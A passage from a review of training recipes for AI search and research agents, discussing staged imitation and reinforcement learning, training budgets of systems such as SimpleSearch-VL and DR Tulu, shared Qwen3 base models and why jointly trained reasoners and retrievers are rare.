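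*A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers searches in which the link between a query and a useful document has to be inferred. It sorts methods by where the reasoning takes place: before retrieval, in the retriever, in the reranker or in a repeated loop. Even systems that do the same job differ in whether their training is staged. Two of the query rewriters it describes are trained with reinforcement learning, but only one, ConvSearch-R1, has an imitation stage first, to make its output format more reliable.

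Wei and colleagues treat finding the right documents as the final goal, whereas the research agents above use search to answer questions. This difference may help explain why so few studies train a reasoner and a retriever together. Researchers who build agents take the search engine as given, and those who work on retrieval often have no reasoner that writes answers.

### Why a popular order may not be the best

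The usual order also puts the cheaper training first. Mid-training and imitation use stored text, while reinforcement learning needs new searches for every trajectory. The Tongyi team produces most of its mid-training data without live search and tests its methods on a local copy of Wikipedia before the final training on the real web. A developer with a limited budget would have reason to choose this order even if another produced a slightly better agent.

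Training budgets differ widely. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter agent for text and images that trained on a machine with eight processors, for about 2 hours by imitation and about 16 by reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement learning took about 128 processor-hours. DR Tulu, with a reasoner of about the same size, used 27,000 processor-hours for its final run, about 200 times as many, though on a different type of processor. Both recipes have the same two stages, but a stage that is worthwhile at one budget may not be at the other.

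The recipes are also not fully independent of one another. Tongyi DeepResearch, DR Tulu, MiroThinker-1.7 and SimpleSearch-VL all start from Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models, so an imitation stage that suits only those models would look like a general rule. Later teams may also have copied earlier recipes, because reusing a design that worked is safer than testing an alternative.

Reports rarely describe failed variants in as much detail as the final system. The Tongyi team mention that learning from all failed trajectories could make training collapse, and the Kimi Team mention that adding images to the imitation stage gave poor results, but each spends only a sentence or two on the problem. Other failures may never be published. If several teams tried simultaneous training and gave up, or found that it made no difference, the published recipes would look the same.

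Finally, the scarcity of jointly trained systems among released agents reflects who controls the search engine, and it is no evidence against training one.
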